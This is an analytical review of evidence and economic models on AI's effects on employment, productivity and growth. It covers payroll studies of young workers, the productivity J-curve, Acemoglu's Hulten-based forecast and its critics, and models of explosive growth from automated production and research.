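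Cheaper coding could also lead firms to hire more programmers, if customers want much more software once it costs less. Otherwise, firms would need fewer. Crane and Soto think an increase in hiring is more likely in the long run, when businesses have had time to develop new products. The slowdown they measured is therefore weak evidence of how many programmers there will be in ten years.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They find no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms has grown about 6 percent since November 2022, and employment in the most exposed group has grown about 4 percent.

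Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared differently. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or being laid off. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has barely diverged between the more and less exposed occupations.

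We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but it could have other causes. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, and have raised the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022 as one alternative explanation. Harvard's David Deming blames remote work. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The same article reports a New York Fed analysis that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) adds a third possible cause, the poor schooling these graduates received during the pandemic.

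Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these ideas by adjusting for each occupation's other characteristics. The figures below compare, in percentage points, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for two sets of firms.

| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −19 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
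| Remote work | −15 | −19 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −6 |
| All of these | −8 | −5 |

Education accounts for at least half of the gap in these data, while interest rates and remote work account for little of it. With all the adjustments made together, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. But graduates may instead be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI.

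The timing is also less clear than it first appears. The exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the others during the pandemic and had lost all of that by November 2022, so Deming is right that a decline was already under way. But a simple return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the gap kept widening for more than three years. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic, and notes that only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023.

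Another objection is that young people without degrees are also struggling to find work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the driver. This is good evidence that the job market for young workers is weak in general, but that weakness does not explain why employment among people of the same age diverges by occupation, including among occupations that employ few graduates.

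The Danish evidence fits an AI explanation less well. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut it any more than other workplaces. But their records end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss some effects of AI, since a firm might hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work later, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI.

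The size of the American effect is uncertain too. ADP's clients over-represent large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an estimate that is consistent with zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. AI probably contributes, given that the gap is concentrated where AI does people's tasks for them, but nobody has yet established how much.

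### Productivity statistics and the J-curve

American labour productivity outside farming rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, with output up 3.7 percent and hours almost flat. Growth figures for single quarters are unreliable, and the bureau had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

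Syverson called a rise of this size substantial but hardly unprecedented. AI may account for some of it, but the average includes the pandemic and three years in which almost nobody used a chatbot at work. The Tribune also reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause this, but so could anything else that makes output grow faster than pay.

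Economists have seen a new technology fail to show up in productivity figures before. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson offered an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a technology like electricity or AI, firms have to retrain staff, redesign how they work and write new software. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but miss much of what it produces, because firms don't sell improvements such as a better way of organising an office.

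Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it moves six of them to redesigning its work around AI. It now makes 94 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls 6 percent, although the six are building something useful. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises 17 percent from its low point, but the real improvement since the start is 10 percent. The statistics understate progress at first and overstate it later, and a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

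Humlum and Vestergaard think the Danish workplaces they studied are in the dip. Employers were paying for training, integration and oversight, with no effect yet on earnings or hours. The software company fits this pattern too, since its developers took about nine months of use to double their output.

People can use the J-curve theory to explain away almost any disappointing figure. Weak productivity could mean that firms are still investing or that the technology is a disappointment, and the productivity figures alone can't show which. But unmeasured investment lowers measured *growth* only while its share of the economy's resources is rising. If that share rose from 1 to 3 percent over four years, it would hide about half a percentage point of growth a year. Hiding three points a year for four years would take a rise from 1 to about 12 percent, and firms could hardly divert so much work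 without anyone noticing. The J-curve could therefore hide a moderate improvement in productivity today, but not a boom on the scale that defines transformative AI.

### From present systems to advanced AI

Each of these estimates applies to particular tools in particular workplaces, and the tools keep changing. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent, and that adding the two kinds of agent brought the total to 180 percent. The Danish study covers chatbots only up to the end of 2024. The economist Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that the research on jobs has limited predictive value because the jobs at risk will change with the technology. He called the findings "collectively inconclusive".

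Even a perfect experiment on current systems could not settle AI's long-run effects on productivity and jobs. In a task-based model where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, AI can take over nine of a job's ten stages and raise output only a little, because people still have to do the tenth. If AI then learns the tenth, that limit disappears. The small effects so far could occur whether the last stages take decades to automate or only a few years. They are compatible with Acemoglu's forecast of a very small gain in productivity and with scenarios in which machines displace most workers.

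Evidence that fits both a modest and a large impact from AI should change opinions only slightly. Suppose a sceptic gives a large transformation a 10 percent chance. She thinks today's small effects had a 90 percent chance of appearing if AI's impact will stay modest, and a 70 percent chance if a large change is coming. Seeing those effects should lower her estimate from 10 percent to about 8 percent. For the same reason, people should be cautious about treating the rapid growth in AI-written code as proof that a transformation has begun.

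Data on the later stages of production would be better evidence. With autocomplete alone, commits rose 36 percent and releases rose 10 percent, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, commits rose 180 percent and releases rose 30 percent, only a sixth as much. So far, the stages done by people have held back a larger share of the gain as the tools have improved. If the next generation raises releases, and people's use of them, nearly as fast as it raises code, then AI is taking over the stages that now limit output. If the share of the gain that reaches releases keeps falling, the modest future looks more likely. The shift to automated review at the company He and colleagues studied could be an early sign of the first outcome, but only if the software keeps working as well with less human checking. Testing that would require data on failures and maintenance costs,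 which they did not have.

Employment is a less direct test because a very productive technology can increase hiring where demand is elastic. Still, an employment gap that stays confined to beginners, or closes as hiring recovers, would suggest a limited effect. Rising separations among experienced staff, mainly at firms that use AI heavily, would suggest that AI can replace whole jobs.

The J-curve implies that measured productivity growth should pick up once firms stop increasing what they spend on retraining and reorganisation. If growth stays near 2 percent after that, the hidden gains probably never existed. Growth of 5 or 6 percent for several years, in services and manufacturing as well as software, would be strong evidence of a transformation. Establishing that from national statistics would take years, whereas counts of software releases and app use are available every month.

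## Why do some economists forecast only a small effect on growth?

Most economists who forecast a small effect use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy where firms will use AI by AI's cost savings there. With Acemoglu's inputs, TFP is about 0.7 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Other economists have used larger inputs and got results ten times as big, but even those fall short of transformative AI. The formula is sound for small changes. The dispute is mainly over the inputs, most of which describe AI systems much like those of 2023.

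### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to AI, it is

$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of the economy's costs, and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce everything it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources. If those resources go to other uses, output rises by about 0.5 percent.

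Firms would also respond to the lower price, perhaps by keeping more detailed accounts or moving staff to other work. The theorem leaves out these responses because they hardly matter when the change is small. In a competitive economy, a worker adds about as much value in her present job as in the next best one, so moving a few workers adds little value. For a given saving, the effect is the same whether the software replaces the bookkeeper or helps her work faster.

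An impressive tool can have a tiny effect on the economy if the task it improves is a small share of GDP. For example, halving the cost of a task that accounts for a thousandth of GDP raises total factor productivity by only 0.05 percent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published in *Economic Policy* (online in October 2024, in print in 2025), Acemoglu (2024) calculates the best-known forecast of this kind from four numbers.

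Acemoglu begins with the share of work that AI could affect. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations, by how much of each task AI could do. Their ratings allow for software that developers might build on top of language models. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the economy.

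AI will not be worth its cost in every task exposed to it. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, the analysis of images by machine, and found that automation would pay in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied their figure to every kind of AI because he had no equivalent for language models. Exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the economy, so the tasks worth automating would make up 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent.

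He estimates the saving in labour costs at 27 percent, the average of two early chatbot experiments that found gains of 40 percent in professional writing and 14 percent in customer support. He leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster, because the task was unusually narrow. Wages are only part of a firm's costs, so he multiplies the 27 percent by labour's share of costs in the exposed industries, 0.535, and gets an overall saving of 14.4 percent.

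The whole calculation is then

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066,$$

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which he gives as about 0.064 percentage points a year. Many articles still quote 0.71 percent, the figure in the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The labour share seems to account for the difference. Economists who worked from the draft cite a share of 0.57, and putting that into the formula gives 0.71 percent.

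GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or by up to 1.56 percent if investment booms.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as writing standard code, success depends on a few simple steps and anyone can see whether the result works. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. A system that can only imitate doctors will tend to perform like the average doctor. Acemoglu classifies about 73 percent of exposed work as easy and assumes that AI saves 7 percent of labour costs in the rest, half the customer-support figure, which lowers his forecast to 0.53 percent.

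The 7 percent is a guess, as he makes clear, and the argument behind it doesn't account for cost. A machine that diagnosed only as well as an average doctor could still save a great deal of money if it cost much less than the doctor.

Acemoglu does not regard his forecast as dismissive. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) quotes him as saying, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years." But nobody could confirm an effect of this size from national statistics, because the latest revision to a single quarter's annualised growth was ten times as large.

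### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula but replace three of his four numbers. They put exposure at 60 percent, based on a study that rated the abilities each job requires rather than its tasks. They expect AI to be profitable in 50 percent of exposed tasks and to save 40 percent of labour costs where firms use it. The formula then gives a gain of 6.8 percent over the decade, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

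Their strongest objection is to the 23 percent figure. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using prices at the time, so applying it to a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If costs fell 22 percent a year, as computing costs had been, automating about half of exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years. If they fell 50 percent a year, the share would be about 80 percent. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost of an AI system, which also needs data and programmers. He considers even a 10 percent annual fall aggressive, and that would raise the share to 30 percent and his forecast to about 0.9 percent.

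Aghion and Bunel are right that the share of exposed tasks in which AI is profitable should rise, but even if it reached 100 percent, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of only 2.9 percent over ten years. Most of the disagreement is about exposure, where Aghion and Bunel's case is weaker. Two studies that rated tasks directly put exposure at 18.5 and 19.9 percent. With 20 percent exposure and their other inputs unchanged, Aghion and Bunel's forecast falls from 0.68 to 0.23 percentage points a year. They also apply savings measured in writing, coding and customer support to most of the economy, including work that may have little in common with those tasks.

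Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, estimate the effect one industry at a time. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), they forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, which rises more because firms also add capital. In their later paper on the G7 countries, summarised in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, they assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30 percent more productive. They do not multiply this by the labour share, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees her computer and her desk. This alone nearly doubles their estimate compared with Acemoglu's method.

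| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | OECD, for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 60% | From 10–30% in farming, mining and construction to 50–80% in finance and software |
| Share of exposed work where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 30% to about 60% by 2034 |
| Saving or gain per task | 27% | 40% | 30% |
| Multiplied by labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | No |
| Extra growth, points a year | 0.06 (TFP) | 0.68 (TFP) | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |
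| Main reasons for the gap with Acemoglu | | Exposure (3 times his), then profitable use (2.2 times) | Faster adoption, wider exposure and no labour-share adjustment |

The OECD's industry detail also allows for the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. If AI makes legal and financial services much cheaper but customers want only slightly more of them, spending shifts to industries that AI has barely improved, such as construction, and average productivity growth slows. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) gives their latest estimate, a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP a year across 65 American industries. They find that the Baumol effect stays small if customers switch readily between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely.

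The same framework can produce larger estimates. In 2023 Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was 60 percent of the economy, which gives an overall gain of 18 percent. They did not subtract tasks where using AI would be unprofitable. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year from records of how people use its Claude models. Because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well, these records may overstate the saving on exposed work in general.

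Aghion and Bunel compare their result with the effects of earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during electrification in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Using these figures as a forecast assumes that AI will be about as important as electricity or the computer.

### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the approximation barely affects Acemoglu's forecast. If workers can move freely between tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value he uses, a full calculation with his inputs gives a TFP gain of 0.69 percent, compared with 0.66 percent from the theorem.

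The theorem fails when AI changes a large part of the economy. Suppose AI cuts costs by 90 percent in half of all work. The theorem gives a gain of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. The full calculation also depends on how easily one task can replace another, measured by the elasticity of substitution. It gives a gain of 131 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and 450 percent with an elasticity of 2. When the change is small, the elasticity hardly affects the result. Models of tasks that resist automation, which a later section covers, mostly deal with large changes like this one.

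The formula also gives an idea of what a transformation would require. Under the definition by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, TFP growth would have to at least triple. From 1.3 percent a year, that would mean adding at least 2.6 points a year, or at least 26 percent over a decade. With Acemoglu's labour share, firms would have to use AI in about 70 percent of the economy and save about 70 percent of labour costs there. The theorem therefore shows that AI will have a modest effect if it does a limited number of tasks somewhat more cheaply, not that transformative AI is impossible.

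### Improving AI

Cunningham's main criticism of economists is that they "effectively assume that AI will not get any better", as he writes of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025).

He is mostly right. Acemoglu takes his estimates of the savings from experiments with tools of the ChatGPT-3.5 era. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI gets cheaper but not better at any given task. The OECD's scenarios with "expanded" capabilities add new software to the language models of 2023. The exposure ratings do include software that did not yet exist, but Acemoglu sets aside Eloundou and colleagues' most ambitious measure as too speculative for the next decade. One forecast in Cunningham's survey, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, does assume that the saving grows, from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. It still puts the gain in GDP by 2035 at only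 1.5 percent, because it assumes that AI affects only a tenth to a seventh of the economy.

Better tools do not necessarily bring proportionally larger savings. Programmers on GitHub wrote far more code with AI agents, but their releases rose much less. Acemoglu's estimate of 27 percent savings may therefore be far out of date for writing code but still about right for producing software. His forecast is more likely to be wrong because of his estimate of exposure, the share of the economy that AI affects. If AI learns to do most of the work in the 80 percent of the economy that he leaves out, the savings measured in early experiments will matter little to the outcome.

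Acemoglu defends his forecast on the grounds that he chose a ten-year horizon and expects progress on hard tasks to be slow. He writes that revolutionary effects "cannot be completely ruled out", but that there was so far no evidence of them and his article does not address them. His forecast therefore applies only if AI remains a tool for particular tasks, a condition that summaries often omit.

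He also gives reasons to expect less than 0.66 percent. One is the J-curve, whose flat part lasted at least 20 years for digital technology, according to research he cites. Another is that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI, but that figure is based on data from 2019, so it is weak evidence now.

### New products and faster research

The formula measures savings on work that people already do, so it misses goods and jobs that do not yet exist. Much of the benefit of electricity and the internet came from new products. Acemoglu agrees that new goods and jobs could matter more than the savings. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and because useful new tasks may need new institutions first. The second reason is a judgement about companies' priorities, which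 can change well within ten years.

Some new products could also do harm. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using Instagram or TikTok while others used it, but would also pay $19 a month for everyone in their network to stop. On these figures, each dollar of revenue comes with a net loss of about 36 cents. If AI created similar products worth 2 percent of GDP, measured output would rise by 2 percent while people became worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. The example shows that GDP can mislead, but the size of the harm is speculative. Acemoglu arrives at 2 percent partly by counting all of Google's revenue, and few people would pay for everyone to stop using web search.

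Leaving out research matters more when forecasting long-run growth, because cheaper production raises growth only while firms are adopting AI. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI that helps produce ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, and they call their estimate a lower bound in that respect. They do not estimate the size of this effect, and they note that scientists would still have to test millions of proposed materials in the laboratory. They also warn that growth could be lower if a few large firms used their control over data and computing power to keep out new competitors.

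Baily and his co-authors assumed, rather than estimated, that faster innovation would add one percentage point a year to growth, on top of their 18 percent gain. Output would then nearly double in 20 years, compared with a rise of 33 percent in the official projection they started from. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on how it treats faster innovation. Acemoglu excludes it because he thinks AI is unlikely to bring large-scale advances in science within ten years.

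He signed the July 2026 statement because he thinks the industry should redirect the technology. He closes the article with the same argument, writing that much bigger gains are available if the industry turns to tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information.

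## Under what conditions would AI make growth explode?

In economists' models, AI can make growth explode in two ways. Machines can take over production, including the production of more machines, so that output no longer depends on the number of workers. Machines can also take over research, so that better technology speeds up the research that improves it further. In almost every standard model, automating production is enough for growth far above 2 percent. Automating research is enough only if research capacity grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Neither has happened yet, though AI already does some of the research behind new AI systems.

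### Machines that build machines

An economy's capital stock grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. If people save a fraction $s$ of output $Y$, and a fraction $d$ of the capital stock $K$ wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - d .$$

Suppose people save 24 percent of output, a year's output equals one third of the capital stock, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 percent to the capital stock each year, so capital grows by 3 percent after depreciation. Saving alone could not sustain that growth today, because new machines need people to work with them. If the workforce and technology stood still, each new machine would add less output than the one before. With capital earning a third of income, growth would stop once the capital stock had doubled, with output only about a quarter higher.

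If machines can do everything that workers do, a shortage of workers never makes additional machines less productive. Each unit of capital then yields the same output $q$ however much capital there is, and the economy grows at the rate $sq - d$, where $s$ is the share of output saved and $d$ is the depreciation rate, for as long as people keep saving that share. If $s$ is 24 percent and $d$ is 5 percent, growth is 3 percent when $q$ is one third and 11 percent when $q$ is two thirds. This kind of capital can reproduce itself, and Trammell and Korinek interpret $q$ as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

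Even 11 percent is below the range that economists call explosive. With the same saving and depreciation, 30 percent growth requires a $q$ of about 1.5, so that machines produce their own value in eight months instead of three years. But $q$ would probably rise, because firms would have a strong incentive to make machines that build machines faster. Growth would climb from 3 to 30 percent in about 75 years if $q$ rose from one third by 2 percent a year, and in about 15 years if it rose by 10 percent a year.

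Trammell and Korinek show that growth would still accelerate under the usual utility function with a constant $\gamma$, even if people saved less as they got richer. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) found that it would also accelerate without machines taking over every task, as long as automation outpaced the building of machines. Firms would then have more tasks that machines could do than machines to do them, so one more machine would directly replace some human work.

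Full automation may arrive even if machines never improve. Hanson's 2001 model includes machines that can do any job but cost too much to use. If wages keep rising while the machines' cost stays the same, firms will eventually switch. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably happen eventually if it is possible at all, however expensive. But the argument doesn't establish when. If a machine cost 20 times as much as the worker it replaced, wages growing at 2 percent a year would take about 150 years to catch up.

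Natural resources could slow this kind of growth. Suppose that land, energy and minerals together earn 5 percent of income and that machines earn the rest. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

$$g_Y = g_A + 0.95\,g_Y, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{0.05},$$

where $g_A$ is TFP growth. At 1.3 percent TFP growth, output would grow 26 percent a year. The same formula with today's capital share of about one third gives 2 percent. So scarce resources would stop growth from accelerating for ever, but it could still settle at more than ten times its present rate.

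That calculation assumes that firms can partly replace scarce resources with more machines. If they cannot, resources eventually limit output. The limit may be high, since the Earth receives more than 5,000 times as much energy in sunlight as people use. But if output and energy use both grew 30 percent a year, the economy would need all of that sunlight after a little over 30 years. Physical limits would therefore end explosive growth fairly soon, but would not prevent it from starting.

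### Machines that do research

The standard equation for technological progress is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,S^{\lambda}A^{\phi} .$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $dA/dt$ is how much it improves in a year. $S$ is research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent $\lambda$ describes the effect of having more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Better tools and earlier results raise it, while running out of easy ideas lowers it, possibly below zero.

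Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $\theta S^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$. If $\phi$ is below one, growth slows as technology advances unless research input keeps rising. Automated research lets it rise without more people. Better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines to do research, so $S$ rises roughly in proportion to $A$. Writing $S = cA$, with $c$ constant, turns the equation into

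$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi} .$$

Everything now depends on the combined exponent $\lambda + \phi$. Below one, growth still slows as technology advances. At exactly one, growth is constant. Above one, each advance speeds up the next, and $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date, which is an economic singularity in the strict sense. From an initial growth rate $g_0$, the time remaining is

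$$T = \frac{1}{(\lambda+\phi-1)\,g_0} .$$

A singularity of this kind can be very slow to arrive. The table starts from growth of 2 percent.

| Combined exponent | Years until growth reaches 4% | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 125 | 233 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 93 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 47 | 50 |

With an exponent of 1.2, growth would be only 3.3 percent after a century. Even in a model with a singularity, growth could therefore accelerate too slowly for anyone alive today to notice.

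### Are ideas too hard to find?

The condition $\lambda + \phi > 1$ means that the ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ exceeds one. Economists can estimate this ratio from history, because under steady progress it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. According to Trammell and Korinek, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, puts the ratio at about one third for the whole economy, meaning that research input has had to grow about three times as fast as technology.

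On that estimate, automating research alone would not produce a singularity, or even steady growth if the population stayed constant. If the population grew 1 percent a year, automation would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) put the ratio higher, at about three fifths, because they think research has attracted less able people as it has expanded. An AI company could avoid that problem by copying its best model. Long-run growth would then rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent, a much bigger gain but still not an explosion.

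A ratio below one does not rule out a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many researchers as the world has now. The capacity of those chips has doubled roughly every ten months. If research input kept doubling that quickly, then with Bloom's ratio of one third it would eventually support technological growth of around 30 percent a year. Chip production cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, but it has room to expand, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP. Meanwhile, automated researchers might also work out how to automate production.

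Estimates for single industries are much higher than Bloom's average. Semiconductor research has a ratio of about 5 if none of the industry's progress came from discoveries made elsewhere, since chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the ratio is probably above one, meaning that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. They expect that AI that can do all AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months, even with a fixed stock of chips.

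Applying these historical ratios to automated research is risky, partly because they show whether growth would explode but not how quickly, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out. With a ratio of 2 and growth starting at 2 percent, the singularity is 100 years away if $\lambda$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.5. It is 500 years away if $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 0.9, because extra researchers mostly get in each other's way. Bloom's data cannot distinguish between such cases.

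The older endogenous growth theories give other reasons to doubt that AI would make growth explode. If scientists must run experiments one after another, adding researchers would raise growth only up to a limit, although this might constrain automated research less than human research. In another group of models, firms invest in research only if they expect to profit from an invention before a rival overtakes it. Faster progress leaves them less time to profit, which discourages investment. In an appendix to their 2019 chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones build a case in which automating part of the research process lowers growth, because AI speeds up one stage of innovation and the resulting competition removes much of the reward for the other.

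### Automating production and research together

Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that the two mechanisms reinforce each other. In Trammell and Korinek's version of their model, with a constant population, output is $Y = AK^{\alpha}$ and technology improves according to $dA/dt = \theta A^{\phi}K^{\xi}$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\xi$ measure how much capital contributes to production and to research. If capital keeps pace with output, then $K$ is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Putting this into the research equation gives a singularity when

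$$\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha} + \phi > 1 .$$

The fraction $1/(1-\alpha)$ is the gain from production. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to 1.5 percent more capital when $\alpha$ is one third, and 20 percent more when $\alpha$ is 0.95. Some of that capital goes into research. If machines did all research and Bloom's ratio of one third applied to TFP, a singularity would require $\alpha$ to rise above two thirds. That is twice capital's share of income today but well short of full automation. So even under a pessimistic estimate of research productivity, a singularity is possible if machines also do most of the work in production.

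Trammell and Korinek combine these results with many others. The table gives their main findings about growth; a later section covers wages.

| What AI automates | Main assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology keeps improving and resources set no limit | Keeps accelerating, without reaching infinity at a finite date |
| Production | Resources keep a small, fixed share of income | Settles at a much higher constant rate |
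| Research | Combined exponent below one | Rises somewhat, if the population grows |
| Research | Combined exponent above one | Reaches a singularity |
| Research | Experiments must run in sequence | Rises towards a ceiling |
| Research | Competition limits the reward for inventing | May rise or fall |
| Both | Research feedback is not extremely weak | Reaches a singularity |

They conclude that automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate", whereas automating research may not do so on its own. The conclusion about production is strong because it does not depend on an estimate of how hard ideas are to find. But it assumes that machines can replace people throughout the economy, and most of the work AI does today is on a computer. Tasks that machines cannot do would slow growth in both cases, and the next section covers Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how much.

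### Feedback across several fields of research

AI progress depends on several kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field raise productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth can explode even if no field could sustain the acceleration alone.

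Two fields can produce accelerating growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose software and chip research both have a ratio of 0.6, so that 1 percent more research input eventually makes software or chips 0.6 percent better. Suppose also that better software and better chips each let an AI company run more automated researchers. If the extra researchers work only on software, the first 0.6 percent improvement provides 0.6 percent more research input, which improves software by another 0.36 percent, and each further gain is smaller. If they work in both fields, software and chips each improve by 0.6 percent. Research input then rises by 1.2 percent, which is more than the original increase, and each further round is larger than the last.

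Growth explodes when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of feedback strengths is above one. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists say more simply that growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Davidson and his co-authors calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years if machines do all software research and just 5 percent of the research in other fields. The six years start only once software research is fully automated, and people still do some of that work at every AI company. Davidson and his co-authors also report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough, but how quickly it will advance remains an open question.

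These models mostly count AI progress as an increase in the number of automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model treats many weak researchers as equal to one excellent one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research problems need ability that more researchers cannot replace, making existing AI cheaper to run will not be enough. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also starts from the models' omission of improvements in ability, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he regards a model of efficiency alone as something of a lower bound. Both arguments are sound, and which effect is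 larger depends on how hard it is for existing systems to build more capable ones.

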